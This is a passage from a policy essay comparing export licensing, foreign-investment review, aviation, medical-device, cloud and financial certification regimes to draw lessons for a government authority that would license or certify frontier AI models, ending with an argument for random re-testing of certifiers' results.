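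The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose powers Lutnick used against Anthropic in June 2026, ordinarily makes much smaller decisions. An exporter applies to send a particular item to a named user for a stated purpose. Officials at the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments can all review the application, and they can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. If they disagree, the case goes to increasingly senior committees and could eventually reach the president. A 1995 executive order limits the whole process to 90 days.

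BIS shows that a government body can assess large numbers of users and uses. Reuters reported that BIS handled 37,943 export licence applications in fiscal 2023, taking an average of 38 days, and refused 2%. The low refusal rate could mean that exporters don't bother with hopeless applications, that officials solve most problems by attaching conditions to licences, or that they approve too much. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the law keeps most licensing information confidential.

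The weaknesses of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appear mostly after it approves an export. It has only about a dozen officers abroad to check whether goods reached the right user and stayed there. AI licensing would have an advantage here, because a developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse far more closely than an exporter can watch a shipped machine. Licensing also depends heavily on how political leaders manage the agency. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck amid turmoil at BIS.

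The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, decides whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. It received 233 full notices in 2023. A review can take 45 days, an investigation another 45, and the president's decision 15 more. Officials often allow a purchase on conditions, such as keeping certain data in the United States, and then have to monitor compliance for years.

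Staffing at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States did not keep up with its caseload. GAO reported in 2018 that the committee's transactions had risen by 55% between 2011 and 2016, while its staff had grown by 11%. Congress responded that year with more money, filing fees and easier hiring. In 2024 GAO still found weaknesses in how member agencies planned staffing for monitoring and decided on enforcement. An AI authority that approved many releases on conditions would also have a growing number of commitments to monitor.

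CFIUS also shows the value and limits of legal safeguards. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond. That rule would have helped Anthropic, which said it had received only verbal evidence. But courts have little control over the final judgement. When Japan's Nippon Steel tried to buy U.S. Steel, the committee could not agree. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and President Trump approved it five months later with new conditions, including a special share that gave the government a veto over some company decisions. The new terms explain part of the reversal, but politics clearly mattered too.

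### Did it help to check the checker?

The cases offer a rough test of whether private certification works when the government can check the certifier, and fails when it can't.

| Case | Could the government check the private work? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX design | Poorly; it had too few engineers and had delegated key documents | The FAA missed the danger of MCAS |
| Boeing production after 2020 | Better, but it aimed its audits badly | A panel blew out in flight |
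| PIP implants | Yes, but the system relied on announced visits by the certifier | The fraud lasted for years |
| FedRAMP | Yes, though slowly | Delay and cost; hackers breached an authorised service |
| FINRA and Stanford | Yes; SEC examiners suspected fraud from 1997 | Neither body acted for years |
| Credit ratings | No; the law barred the SEC from regulating methods | Most top ratings of 2006 mortgage securities failed |
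| Export and investment review | There was no private certifier | Backlogs, weak monitoring and political reversals |

The 737 MAX and credit ratings cases support the idea well. The PIP case also supports it, because government inspectors found what the certifier had missed. The Stanford case is the clearest counterexample, because the overseer was able to check, did so, and was right. The case of Boeing's factories falls in between. An overseer seems to need the skill to find problems, a good way to choose where to look, and managers who will act on what it finds.

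The record is biased towards failures, because investigators write long reports about disasters and hardly any about certifiers that do their jobs. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a field experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

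The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the repeat measurements contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than testing a model for unknown abilities. Still, the experiment is better evidence than any of the scandals, and it supports having a supervisor assign AI certifiers rather than letting developers choose them.

### Pace, secrecy and five companies

Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, but a frontier model may have a successor within months. An authority that copied the CFIUS timetable could spend most of a model's commercial life reviewing it. FedRAMP's recent changes are more encouraging, though they apply to many fairly similar services.

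The number of companies a regulator oversees matters just as much. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it can compare them and expel a bad one without disrupting the market. The FAA can't realistically expel Boeing. An AI supervisor would be closer to the FAA's position, because there are only about five frontier developers. Its staff could get to know each company very well, but would find it hard to punish any of them, especially one whose models government agencies relied on.

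Secrecy will make mistakes about AI access harder to notice. A crash, a ruptured implant or a defaulted bond eventually becomes public, even if the warning signs were hidden. But a foreign intelligence service that misuses an AI model will try to hide it, and officials who find evidence of the misuse may classify it. In this respect, AI access is most like export licensing, the case where outsiders have the least evidence about whether decisions were right.

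AI has one important advantage, because tests are often easy to repeat. The FAA can't redo years of engineering work to check Boeing's delegates, but an agency with access to a model could rerun many of a certifier's tests in days. If a certifier had falsified 20 results and the agency repeated a random 10% of all the results, the chance of missing all 20 would be about 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the certifier had falsified only one, the chance of missing it would be 90%. Random checks would therefore deter habitual cheating, but the agency would still have to repeat every test that could decide a release.
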